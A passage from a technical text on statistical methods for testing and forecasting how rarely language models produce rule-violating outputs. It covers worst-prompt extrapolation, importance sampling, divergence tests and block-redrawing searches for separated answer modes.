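A tester can check a claim about the share of bad prompts by using the rule of three twice. If the tester draws 300 prompts at random, samples 3,000 answers to each, and finds no violations among the 900,000 answers, then with 95% confidence no more than about 1% of prompts have a violation probability above 0.1%. This test does not bound the violation probability of the worst prompt, which the sample may not include.

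### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller evaluation. They estimate the violation probability v for each evaluation prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log v). Using the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it, then extend the line to rarer prompts.

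On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log v for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a violation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, so extending the line gives 10^(−2.67) for one prompt in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for one in 100,000. The extrapolation would therefore predict a prompt that fails about once in 60 attempts, even if no prompt in the evaluation had a violation probability much above one in 10,000.

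Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other wording of the same content.

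Importance sampling can supply a better input. Angell and colleagues estimated the violation probability for 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, and used a random 30% of them to predict the worst case among the rest. If a share F of prompts has a violation probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99.9% and n = 1,000, that is 63%. The predictions were accurate, but new kinds of request would be a harder test, because each request had 25 paraphrases and a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both groups.

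Schwarzer and Niekum explain that extending the line assumes that the tail stays straight as far as the forecast reaches, and that the evaluation includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one of those kinds is too rare to appear in the evaluation but common enough to appear in deployment, the forecast will be too low. Importance sampling has the same problem when the proposal distribution rarely samples a mode. They tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scored by the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. It was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and in one example by a factor of about 60.

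Jones and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast fits. In the password task, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about sixty on passwords held out from training, and it also lowered the worst-case risk. The evaluation must still use prompts like those in deployment. They did not study what happens when the kinds of prompt change, and people trying to break a model will change their prompts on purpose.

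### Probable violations, openings and the target

It is comparatively easy to test whether any violating output has a probability above some level t, because a language model can compute the exact probability of any answer it has written. If a violating output with a probability of at least t exists, 3/t samples will include it 95% of the time. In the original twenty-choice model, testing a level of 0.005 takes 600 samples. About six of them violate the constraint, but none of those six has a probability above 0.005.

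To test the claim that a model complies from every opening, a tester has to supply the openings and sample continuations. In the toy model, a single continuation from three "yes" choices will almost certainly refute that claim. Supporting it is much harder, because the number of possible openings grows exponentially with their length.

A tester can also check closeness to the target directly, by sampling outputs from the model q and averaging log q(y) − log p*(y), which estimates KL(q‖p*). Computing p*(y) requires the original model's probabilities and an estimate of its violation rate. For the untrained twenty-choice model, each compliant sample contributes −0.01 and each violation contributes 4.6, which gives the expected average of 0.036 found earlier. For the model that always answers "no", every sample contributes 1.03, so a single sample is enough to detect the lost variety.

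This test avoids the tensorisation constant because it uses the probabilities of complete outputs. Testing would be harder for someone who could observe only one-token conditionals. *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* gives an efficient test of whether a hidden distribution equals a known one when approximate tensorisation holds. The paper also proves that, for a well-studied class of Ising models where approximate tensorisation fails, no efficient test exists unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

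However, the divergence is too coarse to certify that violations are very rare. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.0001 guarantees only that the total variation distance is at most about 0.007, so the violation rate could still be thousands of times higher than one in a million.

### Redrawing blocks to look for separate kinds of answer

Independent samples show how often each kind of answer occurs, but not how easily the model moves between them. A tester can look for separated modes as follows:

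1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Pick a position at random, keep everything before it, and have the model write the rest again.
3. Record what kind of answer results and whether it complies.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new answer.

Redrawing a block of tokens works better than redrawing one token, because changing one token rarely changes the kind of answer. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (2021) reports that, with a masked language model, larger blocks raised the share of steps that reached a new output from about 12% to 41% in translation, but only from 9% to 20% in free generation. The difference is larger in the twenty-choice model, where Gibbs sampling almost never leaves the violating outputs, while redrawing everything from a random position onward leaves them 12% of the time. Nearly all of these escapes keep at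 most the first three choices.

Early decisions play a similar role in text. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that if a model commits to a decision at position t of an answer of length L, a random cut has only a t/L chance of reaching back that far. If the first five tokens of a 500-token answer commit it to a refusal, 99% of redraws leave that decision unchanged.

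Cutting a solution where the model is uncertain and redrawing the rest produces more varied answers. Zhou and colleagues redrew the rest of a solution to each of a set of maths problems 16 times from several positions. The number of distinct final answers was 63% of the number of redraws at positions where the entropy of the next token had just risen sharply, compared with 47% at positions with the smallest rises. They also prove that, for an idealised tree of equally good options, the number of redraws needed to explore the tree grows with the number of decisions if the cuts favour positions where entropy rises sharply. With random cuts, it grows at least in proportion to the length of the answer divided by the position of the first decision.

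Redrawing methods for language models often serve a different purpose and cannot be used for this check unchanged. *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think* (2025) accepts or rejects each redraw to favour answers to which the model already assigns high probability, because these are more often correct. The usual setting raises every probability to the fourth power, which would shrink the toy model's violating mode from 1% to about one in 96 million. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran such a process for 400 steps and found that the more strongly it favoured probable answers, the more it stagnated among them. A compliance check should accept every redraw from the unmodified model.

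In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also used redrawing with a preference, but one that favoured rare outputs, such as hard-to-read text from a small model trained on children's stories. They combined samples from several preference strengths and reweighted them to estimate how often the original model writes such text. This is importance sampling again, and it too can miss a mode that no run reaches.

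If the process never finds a violation, there may be none, or the process may not have reached one. In the original twenty-choice model, a run that starts from a compliant output reaches a violation about once in 840 redraws. A thousand redraws therefore find no violation about 30% of the time, whereas a thousand independent samples almost always include one. The rule of three does not apply to the number of redraws, because successive answers share much of their text.

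A second run that starts from a known violation makes the check more informative. If the two runs still have different violation rates after many redraws, at least one of them has not explored the whole distribution. If the rates agree, both runs may still have missed a third kind of answer.
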